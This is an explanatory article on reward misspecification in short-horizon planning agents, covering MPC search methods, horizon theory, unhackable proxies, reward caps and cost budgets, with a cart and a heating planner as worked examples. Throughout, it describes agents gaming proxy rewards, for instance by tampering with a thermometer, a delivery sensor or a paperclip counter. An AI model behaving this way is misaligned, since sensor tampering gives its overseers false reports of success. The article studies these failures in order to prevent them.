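# Reward misspecification in planning agents with short planning horizons

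## How a planning agent works and how its objective can be wrong

A planning agent chooses its actions by looking ahead. It uses a model of the world to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, and an objective to give each predicted outcome a numerical score. It then acts on the highest-scoring plan it has found. Engineers use these agents to control robot arms, legged robots and autonomous vehicles. The agents usually look only a limited number of steps ahead, and the score they maximize is often a stand-in for what their designers want. When the stand-in gives the wrong plans the highest scores, researchers call this reward misspecification. How much harm it does depends a good deal on how far ahead the agent looks and how thoroughly it searches.

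### The receding-horizon loop

In control engineering the scheme goes by the name of model predictive control, or MPC. The loop, as Honda (2025) describes it in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, runs like this:

1. Observe the current state of the world.
2. Predict, for each candidate sequence of actions, the states it would produce over the next H steps.
3. Score each sequence with the objective, and pick or assemble the best one.
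4. Execute only its first action, then start again from the new state.

The planning horizon H is the number of future steps that the planner predicts and scores before it acts. This window moves forward with the agent, so the method is called receding-horizon planning. The agent executes only the first action of each plan, then makes a fresh observation and replans, because a fixed list of actions takes no account of surprises along the way. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives this feedback as the reason MPC often succeeds even with an inaccurate model. Some variants execute more than one action before they replan. In *LLMPC*, Maher (2025) had a language model propose three-step plans for moving a mass on a spring, and carried out the first two steps of each plan.

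What the planner maximizes in step 3 is a sum over the predicted steps:

score = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(H−1) + γ^H·V(H)

Here r(i) is the reward that the objective assigns to the predicted state and action i steps ahead. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. V(H) is the terminal value, an estimate of the reward that will follow from the state at the end of the horizon. (Control papers often minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which only changes the sign.) Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) plan with this full sum in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*. They note that plain MPC typically sets γ to 1. If it also has no terminal value, the score is simply the sum of H rewards.

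If a plan's score is only the sum of its H rewards, a car whose plan ends one step short of a wall scores as well as a car whose plan ends on open road. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Hatch and Boots, 2021) calls decisions made with too short a horizon myopic, and notes that an accurate terminal value in effect lets the planner reason over an infinite horizon. An accurate terminal value is hard to get. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) learns one from experience along with the model. For navigation, Hatch and Boots take it from data structures that a path-planning program already builds. A cruder method is to require every plan to end at the target state. A learned terminal value estimates future rewards under the same objective that supplies the H rewards, so it inherits any errors in that objective.

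Planning further ahead has two drawbacks. The first is computation, which grows with the number of candidate plans times the horizon. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, score 256 plans of 20 steps each before every action, a total of 5,120 predicted steps. The second is that a learned model's errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. Hansen, Wang and Su begin training with a horizon of one step and lengthen it as the model improves.

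### Horizon, episode and discount

An episode, meaning one complete run of a task, can be far longer than the planning horizon H. For Bakshi and Bose's simulated walking robots, an episode lasts 200 steps and the planner looks 20 steps ahead, so its first plan covers only a tenth of the episode.

Discounting shrinks distant rewards without dropping any of them. A reward i steps ahead counts with weight γ^i, and the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). *POMRL* (2022) defines the effective planning horizon as this sum. For γ = 0.9 it is 1/0.1, or 10 steps; for γ = 0.99 it is 1/0.01, or 100 steps. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight in both cases (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35, and 0.99 to the hundredth is 0.37). A planner with H = 10 and no discount, by contrast, gives the tenth reward full weight and the eleventh none. *Bridging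 RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity, which governs how much data a learning algorithm needs.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent at a fork whose right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted total is 50γ − 50γ². This is 12.5 at γ = 0.5, but only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99, where the loss counts almost as much as the gain, and 4.5 at γ = 0.1, where neither counts for much. The agent takes the right-hand branch at intermediate discount factors and the left-hand one at very small and very large ones. If a cutoff replaces the discount, the right-hand branch is worth 50 at H = 2, because the loss falls outside the window, and 0 at H = 3.

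### How the planner searches

A robot arm has infinitely many possible action sequences, so no planner can score them all. A sampling-based planner scores a limited number of randomly drawn sequences, called proposals. The simplest version, random shooting, keeps only the best proposal. Honda explains that the number of proposals random shooting needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities being controlled.

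The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses samples more efficiently by drawing them in rounds. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution over action sequences. Each round draws n sequences, keeps the k with the highest scores, and refits the distribution's mean and spread to those k for the next round. In the version that *CEM-GD* (2021) describes, after the last round the planner executes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence from any round.

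Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps all its proposals and lets the good ones count for more. Each proposal gets a weight proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ (lambda), the temperature, is a number that the designer sets. The planner averages the proposals with these weights and executes the first action of the average. Suppose that three plans score 10, 9 and 5. With λ = 3 their weights are 52, 38 and 10 percent. With λ = 0.1 the top plan takes more than 99.99 percent. As λ falls toward zero the average becomes the best proposal alone, and as λ grows it becomes a plain average of everything drawn. (Hansen, Wang and Su combine the two methods, weighting only the top k, and their temperature multiplies the score instead of dividing it, so a high value there does what a low λ does here.)

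If half the weight lies on plans that pass an obstacle on the left and half on plans that pass it on the right, the averaged plan may lead straight into the obstacle. Honda calls this failure mode-averaging. The result also depends on where the proposals come from. MPPI usually draws them as random variations on the plan from the previous step. Bakshi and Bose draw theirs around the plan of a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. That policy then serves as a reference policy, and the planner departs from it only to a limited extent.

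Search is "harder" the more the executed plan depends on the highest scores the planner finds. Lowering λ makes search harder by shifting weight to the top-scoring plans. Drawing more samples also makes it harder, because the top score tends to rise with the number of samples, N. If scores are normally distributed and N is large, the top score is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. At a fixed, moderate λ, the effect of extra samples levels off because the weights stay spread over many plans. At a very low λ, the planner acts on each new highest-scoring plan. In CEM, the corresponding setting is the share of proposals that survive each round, and a smaller share means harder search.

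When the objective is right, harder search usually finds better plans. In Maher's spring problem, the cost of the language model's best plan averaged 8.21 times that of the exact solution when the model proposed one plan, and 1.30 times when it proposed fifteen. When the objective is wrong, the settings that control how hard the planner searches also indicate how strongly it optimizes for the error. Bakshi and Bose's planner ranks its plans with a learned reward model, or scorer, and they describe temperature, sample count and surviving share as "an optimization budget against the scorer".

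### True and proxy objectives

The true objective is the measure of success the designers care about. The proxy objective is the measure the planner uses, and r(i) and V(H) in the sum above are both part of it. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), either designers write a proxy formula by hand to approximate a complicated goal, or a program infers a proxy from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent.

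Here, misspecification means a difference between the proxy and the true objective that changes which plans rank highest. Other differences do no harm. If the proxy overrates every plan by the same amount, neither the ranking nor the MPPI weights change. If it multiplies every reward by ten, the ranking is still the same, but MPPI favors the highest-ranked plans more strongly, exactly as if λ had been divided by ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* defines reward hacking more loosely, requiring only that the proxy give some state and action a far higher reward than the true objective does. That condition is not enough for a planner, because a greatly overrated state is harmless if no proposed plan reaches it. Even a slight overestimate can matter when two plans are nearly tied, because it can change which one ranks higher.

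Objectives go wrong in different ways, and a planner that runs the heating in a house can illustrate them.

An objective can be wrong because it leaves something out. If it includes warmth and the electricity bill but not fresh air, the highest-scoring plan keeps every vent shut, because opening one loses heat and adds nothing to the score.

An objective can also include the right things but weight them wrongly. The designers add fresh air to the objective but give it a very small weight compared with warmth. Stale air now lowers a plan's score, but by so little that the planner still chooses warmth over fresh air every time.

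An objective can be wrong because it relies on a signal the planner can manipulate. Suppose the planner measures warmth with one thermometer on a shelf and can also switch on a lamp beside it. The lamp is cheaper to run than the radiators, so the planner uses the lamp, and the reading climbs to 21 degrees while the room stays cold.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give a similar classification for agents that learn by trial and error, using traffic control as an example. In "misweighting", the proxy values the right things in the wrong proportion, such as by penalizing hard acceleration too little and so tolerating extra emissions. A "scope" error is a kind of omission. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into side streets. An "ontological" error uses one quantity in place of another, such as average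 vehicle speed instead of average commuting time. Higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes, but an agent can raise average speed without shortening commutes, much as the lamp raises the thermometer reading without warming the room. These categories overlap, since using the reading from a thermometer on a shelf in place of the room's temperature also leaves out the rest of the room.

A small error in the reward can change which plan an agent chooses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a faulty reward as r = α·q + (1−α)·s, where q is what people really find acceptable, s is a spurious feature that also earns reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. If α = 0.9, a plan with q = 0.9 and s = 0 earns 0.81, but a plan with q = 0.8 and s = 1 earns 0.82 and wins. When the agent compares only a handful of ordinary plans,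 there may be none with s anywhere near 1, and the faulty reward still leads to a good choice. When it compares thousands and picks the one with the highest reward, such a plan is much more likely to turn up and determine the action. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

### Errors in the model are a different fault

A planner can also fail because its predictions are wrong. The heating planner may expect a radiator to warm the room in ten minutes when it takes forty. Such an error can look like misspecification from outside, since in both cases a plan scores well and turns out badly. Searching harder makes both problems worse, because a planner that searches a faulty model thoroughly will find the plans that the model overrates. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes planning with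 a smaller discount factor than the task's own, so that the planner relies less on distant predictions. More data makes those predictions more trustworthy, so the planner can look further ahead. For small random test problems with a true γ of 0.99, the theoretical bound on the loss was lowest at a planning discount of 0 when the model had fewer than 50,000 samples, and at the full 0.99 when it had more than 900,000.

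None of that data corrects the objective. At each step, the receding-horizon loop observes where the last action led and compares it with the model's prediction, so after ten minutes the thermometer reading shows that the radiator heats slowly. But the loop never observes the true objective. In the lamp example, the model correctly predicts that the thermometer will read 21 degrees, so the comparison reveals no error. Bakshi and Bose separate the two faults in their main experiments by letting the planner use the simulator itself as its model. Its predictions then cannot be wrong, so any loss that appears only with the learned scorer must come from the scorer.

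They also ran the planner on the true reward. This comparison matters because a short horizon can lead to a bad plan even when the model and objective are both correct. Their simulated one-legged hopper did worse under hard search even with the true reward. In most runs it fell before the episode ended, and a score over 20 steps could not include a fall that happened later.

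## What theory says about the length of the horizon

The simulated hopper fell after the twentieth step, the last one its planner took into account. Shortening the horizon causes some failures, because the planner ignores later harm it should avoid, and prevents others, because it also ignores later rewards that would make a bad plan score well. A small example with exact numbers shows both effects.

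### A delivery cart

A cart has one package to deliver. Its proxy objective adds 1 for each delivery that a sensor at the door counts and subtracts 0.1 for each move. The true objective adds 1 only if the package actually arrives, subtracts the same 0.1 per move, and subtracts 2 if the cart breaks a vase. The cart can stay still or take one of three routes, which separate at the first move.

| Plan | Moves | Proxy score without the vase | Proxy score with the vase | True score |
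|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut (breaks the vase on its first square) | 3 | 0.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Detour | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block the sensor (it counts two deliveries, but no package arrives) | 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

The designers want the cart to take the detour. The planner uses no discount and no terminal value, and each route gives its reward only on the last move. If H is smaller than the number of moves in a route, the route's score includes its penalties but not its reward, so idling scores higher. The next table shows the cart's choice for three versions of the proxy. In the last version, the penalty for the vase arrives only at step 6, when someone inspects the room.

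| Proxy | H = 1–2 | H = 3–4 | H = 5 | H = 6 | H = 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the vase | idle | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut | block sensor |
| Charges for the vase at once | idle | idle | detour | detour | block sensor |
| Charges for the vase at step 6 | idle | shortcut | shortcut | detour | block sensor |

If the proxy has no penalty for the vase, no horizon produces the detour. With an immediate penalty, horizons of 5 and 6 produce it, and with a late penalty, only a horizon of 6 does. From H = 7, the cart blocks the sensor under all three proxies, because the vase penalty does not apply to blocking the sensor.

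The good horizons depend on the layout of the room as well as on the objective. The shortest is 5 because the detour takes five moves, and the longest is 6 because blocking the sensor takes seven. If blocking the sensor took only four moves, it would score 1.6 from H = 4 onward, and the cart would not take the detour at any horizon.

### What the cutoff hides

A planner with horizon H cannot deliberately choose a plan whose payoff lies more than H steps away. At H = 6, the best return it can predict for the sensor route is −0.6, the total penalty for six moves. Blocking the sensor is a multi-step reward hack, an unwanted strategy that earns high proxy reward only through several steps that work together. A short enough horizon prevents the agent from planning such a hack from the start. MONA, a training method from 2025, is based on this idea.

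The cart can still end up blocking the sensor when its initial plan does not include doing so. Suppose the first square of the sensor route has a charging point that gives a reward of 1, once, and the proxy does not count the vase. At H = 6, the best plan is to visit the charging point, return and take the shortcut, for a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The cart makes the first move of that plan and replans. It is now six moves from blocking the sensor, so a plan to block it fits within the horizon and scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Going back to deliver the package scores only 0.6, so the cart goes on to block the sensor.

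The opposite problem occurs when the penalty comes after the horizon. If the penalty for breaking the vase arrives at step 6 and H is 5, the shortcut scores 0.7 and the cart takes it. When the cart replans after its first move, the penalty is within the horizon, but the vase is already broken. Every remaining plan now includes the same −2, so the ranking of plans does not change and the cart finishes its delivery.

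A horizon that only just covers the delay may not be enough either. Suppose the charge always comes five steps after the vase breaks, and the cart may wait before it sets off. At H = 6 it can wait one step and then take the shortcut, which pushes the charge to step 7, outside the window. That plan scores 0.7, while the detour scores 0.5. The cart waits one step, replans, finds the same plan best, and so keeps waiting indefinitely.

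A terminal value adds an estimate of the reward beyond the horizon to a plan's score. With H = 3 and a terminal value that correctly estimates the rest of the true objective, the first three moves of the detour score −0.3 and the remaining two moves and the delivery are worth 0.8, so the detour scores 0.5. The shortcut scores −1.3 and the sensor route −0.7, so the cart takes the detour despite looking only three steps ahead. If the terminal value instead estimates future *proxy* reward just as accurately, the first three moves toward the sensor score −0.3 and the rest of that route is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The total of 1.3 is the highest of any route, so the cart heads for the sensor, which it could not have planned to do at H = 3 without a terminal value.

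Terminal values also contain estimation errors. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) lists approximate value updates and a wrong model as sources of error in planners that look several steps ahead. An error of size e in the terminal value changes a plan's score by γ^H·e. At H = 20, that is 12 percent of the error if γ = 0.9, 82 percent if γ = 0.99, and all of it if γ = 1. The size of e depends on the training data. If the designers train the cart's terminal value on trips that end at step 5, the estimate will not include a charge that arrives at step 6.

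### What a short horizon costs when the objective is right

A planner with a short horizon can choose badly even when its objective is correct, but discounting limits how much reward it can miss. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* cites an older result that in a discounted problem, an agent can come within any chosen margin of the best policy by planning to some finite depth. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after step H add up to at most γ^H/(1−γ). A planner needs 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99 to bring this bound below 1. A planner that uses γ = 1 on a long task has no such guarantee.

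The loss can be large even in tiny problems. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 0.5 twice and the right branch gives 0 and then 2. The right branch has twice the total reward, but a discounting agent compares 0.5 + 0.5γ with 2γ and goes left whenever γ is below 1/3. In a second example, each step on a grid carries a penalty of 1, or 0.5 in a puddle at the center, and the penalties end when the agent reaches the goal. The best route has a total reward of −6.5, but with γ below about 0.7 the agent stays in the puddle and collects −11. An observer could mistake this for reward hacking because the designers never meant the agent to stop there, but the reward is what they intended and the failure comes only from the horizon.

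One remedy is to keep the horizon short and change the reward. For tasks of fixed length and any discount factor γ above 0, a substitute reward provably exists whose discounted sum ranks trajectories in the same order as the original total reward. The substitute may have to vary with time, and the result fails at γ = 0. It can be learned by comparing past trajectories by the total reward each one earned. This works only if designers can already measure success over a whole episode. If those totals come from a faulty proxy, the method will train the short-horizon agent to pursue the faulty long-term goal.

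The loss from planning with a short horizon also depends on the environment. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for features that limit this loss when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tighten one of the resulting bounds, which depends on how much the choice of action changes where the agent ends up next and how much values differ between states under the best policy. If either quantity is zero, the bound on the loss is zero. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system that can plan one step at a time without loss because its current suggestions don't influence the outcomes of later ones.

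If actions have no influence on later states, there are no delayed harms for an agent to miss and no multi-step hacks to prevent. In this extreme case, a short horizon doesn't make the agent's plans worse, but it doesn't protect against a wrong objective either. In the cart's room, the first move determines everything that follows, so the horizon greatly affects both the quality of the plans and the protection against a wrong objective.

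### Omitted attributes

The missing vase is one case of an objective that leaves out something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem in a general model that describes the world by a set of attributes. For a content recommender, these might be ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility rises with every attribute, but a resource limit keeps them from all being high at once. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. A robot changes the world continuously, pushing the proxy toward its highest attainable value, or upward without limit if there is none.

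Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the process would not yet have converged.

An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which true utility ends below any given level. The first is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason. The second is that some attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the loss follows for every incomplete proxy of this kind, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The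 first condition is also necessary, because without it the loss is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

In their recommender example, true utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue starts at 1, engagement at 3, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7.3, for a total of 17.3. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Shifting resources toward these two raises the total at first, because they start low, and it can reach a maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which gives a total of about 14.1, less than at the start.

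The planning horizon plays no part in this model. Each small step shifts a little from an attribute the proxy omits to one it includes, which raises the proxy immediately, so a planner with H = 1 would do the same. A short horizon stops the cart from planning to block the sensor, because the reward for that comes only after seven moves, but it does not stop gradual depletion, because each step raises the proxy at once.

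In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising the proxy often enough helps. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Suppose the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, and the robot never lowers an attribute without using the freed resources to raise the proxy. Then any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its starting state. If people choose new attributes before the robot moves the world too far from that state, true utility keeps rising until the most sensitive attributes outside the proxy are as sensitive as the most sensitive ones inside it.

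In the recommender example, the attributes with the lowest values are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right ones to mention at the start, until their values overtake those of the others. The guarantee also needs smooth utility and resource functions. If the robot may waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

The guarantee limits how far the world moves between revisions of the proxy, not how far ahead the robot looks. A planner with H = 3 may travel far outside the safe neighborhood if it runs for a year on one proxy, while a planner with a long horizon can stay inside it if people review the proxy after every small action. Neither arrangement protects the vase, because the robot can break it in a single move.

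### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy reward can be imperfect but never misleading. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy gives the first a strictly higher value and the true reward gives the second a strictly higher value. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is really better, but a change of policy that raises the proxy value never lowers the true value.

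Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' importance can also be either unhackable or hackable. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (a true reward of 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen.

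These examples work because the robot either cleans a room or does not. The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers agents that may also choose at random, in environments with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any action probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The theorem holds however the environment responds to actions, and it still applies if one considers only policies close to the best or only nearly deterministic ones.

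A simplified example shows why randomness has this effect. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and proxy values of 10, 4 and 0, so both rewards rank them in the same order. A fourth policy flips a fair coin at the start and follows either the best or the worst policy, which gives it a value of 5 under both rewards. The middle policy therefore ranks above the coin flip under the true reward but below it under the proxy. Whenever the two rewards differ in the relative spacing of the policies, a mixture like this one can be built that changes the ranking.

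The result is more encouraging if the agent has only a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has some unhackable proxy that neither copies its ranking of the policies nor treats them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem. The theorem fails if the policies differ along only one dimension, meaning that the lists of how often each policy takes each action in each state, treated as points, all lie on a single line. This case is easy to rule out in practice.

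A planner that executes one of a fixed list of action sequences is closer to the finite case. With four possible actions, there are 64 sequences of three steps and about a million of ten steps, and the proxy may misrank each additional plan. For the cart with an immediate penalty for breaking the vase, the plans it can complete in six moves are idling, the shortcut and the detour, and the proxy ranks them correctly. At H = 7, one more plan becomes possible, which the proxy ranks first but the true objective ranks below idling. A short horizon helps here by shortening the list. However, the finite theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the designers may not have found it.

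The definition is also strict, because one wrongly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no planner would ever reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. The test starts from a base policy under which the proxy and true reward are correlated, and counts optimization as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy. If idling is the cart's base policy, taking the shortcut and blocking the sensor both earn less than the base policy. Idling because H is too short for the detour does not, although it wastes an opportunity worth 0.5.

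### Short horizons and inaccurate models

A smaller discount factor also makes a planner less dependent on a poor model, a benefit that is easy to confuse with protection against a bad objective. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain the source of this benefit in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

Their explanation is overfitting, as when a statistical model with too many parameters fits noise. They fix the reward and count the policies that could be optimal under some model of how the world responds. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ grows. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states, provided the highest immediate reward is not the same in every state. With 2 actions and 10 states,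 that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible deterministic policies. A planner with fewer policies to choose from has less room to fit errors in its data.

The resulting bound on lost value has two parts. Write γ\* for the task's own discount factor, R for the largest possible reward and n for the number of samples of each action in each state. With high probability,

loss ≤ R·(γ\* − γ)/((1 − γ\*)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2·S·A·P/δ)/(2n))

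Here P is the number of policies that could be optimal, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The first part of the bound is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears at γ = γ\*. The second part comes from errors in the model and shrinks as n grows. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. The bound is too loose to give useful numbers. With R = 1 and γ\* = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, and the first part alone is 90 at γ = 0.9. But it correctly predicts the pattern found on randomly generated problems with γ\* = 0.99, where the loss in the true environment first fell and then rose as γ increased, and the best γ was higher when the agent had more data.

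The theorem assumes that the agent's reward is the true one. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent estimates the reward from samples of the true reward, so more data still leads to the right objective. Neither version covers a proxy that stays wrong however much data the agent collects. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the argument to rewards inferred from demonstrations.

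The practical advice for the two problems can therefore be opposite. A better model is a reason to plan further ahead. But when the cart receives a prompt penalty for the vase, increasing the horizon from H = 6 to H = 7 makes it switch from the best available plan to sensor tampering, and a perfect model makes the tampering more certain to work.

### The "safe horizon"

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" for errors in the transition model, the part that predicts how the world responds to actions. It is not a limit below which planning is safe in general. The paper compares two transition models, such as the agent's and the real one, and scores policies under both with the same reward. The two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is the definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues, with transition models in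 place of rewards.

A requirement of no reversals is almost impossible to meet. If the agent can use every mixture of action probabilities, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or all policies are equally good under one of them. The paper therefore allows small reversals. It calls two models ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy is better by more than ε under the first model and the other is better by more than ε under the second.

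The safe horizon depends on ε and on the size of the model error, δ. In this theorem δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1,

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than this, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. The theorem bounds the agent's discount factor γ, given the error in its model and a tolerance for wrong rankings, rather than the number of steps a receding-horizon planner may look ahead.

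Suppose the designers tolerate reversals of up to ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step. With δ = 0.01 the safe horizon is 11, or γ of about 0.91. With δ = 0.0001 it is 101, or γ of about 0.99. To plan about ten times as far, the agent needs a model a hundred times as accurate. A simpler and slightly more cautious rule from the same paper is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 and 100 in these cases.

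The proof starts from a known limit, B, on how much a policy's value can change between the two models. If one policy is better by more than ε in the first model and another is better by more than ε in the second, the changes in their values must add up to more than 2ε. Each change is at most B, so B must exceed ε. The safe horizon is where B equals ε.

A two-state example shows that the bound cannot be improved. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, which it can never leave. One button always keeps it in the first state, and the other sends it to the second with probability 0.01. The two models assign these effects to opposite buttons. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe button is worth 11 and the risky one is worth 10. The button that is better under one model is therefore worse by exactly 1 under the other. With any longer horizon, the difference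 exceeds the tolerance.

The theorem does not protect against a wrong objective. As δ approaches zero, the safe horizon goes to infinity, so the theorem sets no limit on how far ahead a cart with a perfect model may plan, even though the cart blocks the sensor from H = 7. The paper also proves that one can recast every case of model exploitation as a case of reward hacking, but not the reverse. In its counterexample, the true reward is given for one action and the proxy reward for another, whatever the state. No error in the transition model can change either ranking, yet the two rewards disagree completely. They disagree even at H = 1, so shortening the horizon cannot help.

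The same style of proof gives a limit on the horizon for wrong rewards, if the proxy is never off by more than e at any step. Over H undiscounted steps, a plan's proxy score then differs from its true score by at most e·H. As long as H ≤ ε/e, no plan can score more than ε higher than another on the proxy and more than ε lower on the true reward. If e is 0.01 and the tolerance ε is 1, the planner may look 100 steps ahead.

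This limit holds only if the error is small in every state, including states that the designers never thought to check. The cart's proxy is off by 2 at the square with the vase, so even a horizon of one step requires a tolerance of 2. The limit also covers only rewards that arrive within the H steps, so a plan can satisfy it and still cause any amount of harm at step H + 1.

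## What theory says about caps, budgets and side-effect penalties

Designers who cannot find every error in a proxy can still limit the damage those errors do. They can cap the reward, which reduces how much the planner can gain from an overrated plan. They can also set a budget for a particular harm, or penalize the planner for any change it makes to the world. The delivery cart from the previous section is a useful test case because its proxy has two separate faults. It gives too much reward for blocking the sensor, and in one version it leaves out the vase.

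### Capping the reward

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, considers an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips. The agent could make more paperclips. It could also alter the sensor, or the computer that reads it, to produce a reading as large as 10^10000. Even a 1 percent chance of such a reading outweighs any honest production. Holtman's remedy is to replace the reward with

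min(M, reward)

where M is a constant. No plan can now earn more than M in one step, so tampering can never be worth more than

B = M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1−γ)

For a planner that looks H steps ahead without a discount, the limit is H·M. With M = 5,000, B is 500,000 at γ = 0.99, while a planner with H = 20 can expect at most 100,000. Tampering still diverts as many resources from making paperclips as before. Holtman therefore argues that the cap alone will be enough to suppress tampering in some cases.

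A cap of 1 on the cart's delivery reward lowers the score for blocking the sensor from 1.3 to 0.3, below the detour's 0.5. If the proxy also includes an immediate penalty for the vase, the cart takes the detour at every horizon of 5 or more. If the proxy ignores the vase, the cart takes the shortcut, which still scores 0.7. The cap doesn't change that score because the shortcut makes only one real delivery, so its reward never exceeds 1, and capping the reward doesn't add the missing penalty for the vase.

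When two plans both reach the cap, the one with the lower total move penalty scores higher. Blocking the sensor loses to the detour because it takes seven moves instead of five. If blocking took four moves, it would score 0.6 and win. A cap on each step also lets tampering collect reward repeatedly. Suppose the blocked sensor keeps counting one delivery per step after the seventh move. By step 8 it has counted two deliveries, for a score of 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, and by step 10 it has counted four, for 3.3, without ever exceeding 1 in a single step. A cap on the plan's total reward would prevent this, but the planner would have to keep track of the reward it had already collected. Otherwise each new plan could collect reward up to the full cap again.

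Choosing M is difficult. Holtman suggests a high estimate of the reward the agent could earn honestly, even after drastic improvements in its methods. A high cap does not limit the reward for honest work, but it still lets the agent gain from tampering. With any cap above 1.2, the cart goes back to blocking the sensor once H reaches 7. With a cap below 0.5, the detour scores less than idling. The designers therefore need a fair estimate of the value of an honest delivery. A suitable M may also change over the agent's lifetime, so Holtman proposes an input terminal through which people can update it, in a design meant to suppress the agent's incentive to manipulate the updates.

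A cap also makes it possible to set a penalty that outweighs any gain from tampering. Holtman would place alarms around the paperclip counter and the computer, and subtract a multiple of the cap B whenever an alarm reports a breach. If a plan has a 99 percent chance of evading the alarms and the multiplier is 200, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200B = 2B, twice the most that the plan could gain. For a short-horizon planner, this works only if the alarm would sound within the H steps. But a very high multiplier can lead the agent to build defenses around the alarmed zones, which wastes resources and might endanger bystanders.

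### Budgets for named harms

A cost budget limits how much of a named harm a plan may cause. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[Σ γ^t·r(t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t·c(t)] ≤ d

The rewards r and the discount factor γ are as before, c(t) is the amount of harm at step t, d is the budget, and E stands for the average over chance events. A common way to solve it is to put a price μ (mu) on the harm and maximize the Lagrangian:

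E[Σ γ^t·r(t)] − μ·(E[Σ γ^t·c(t)] − d)

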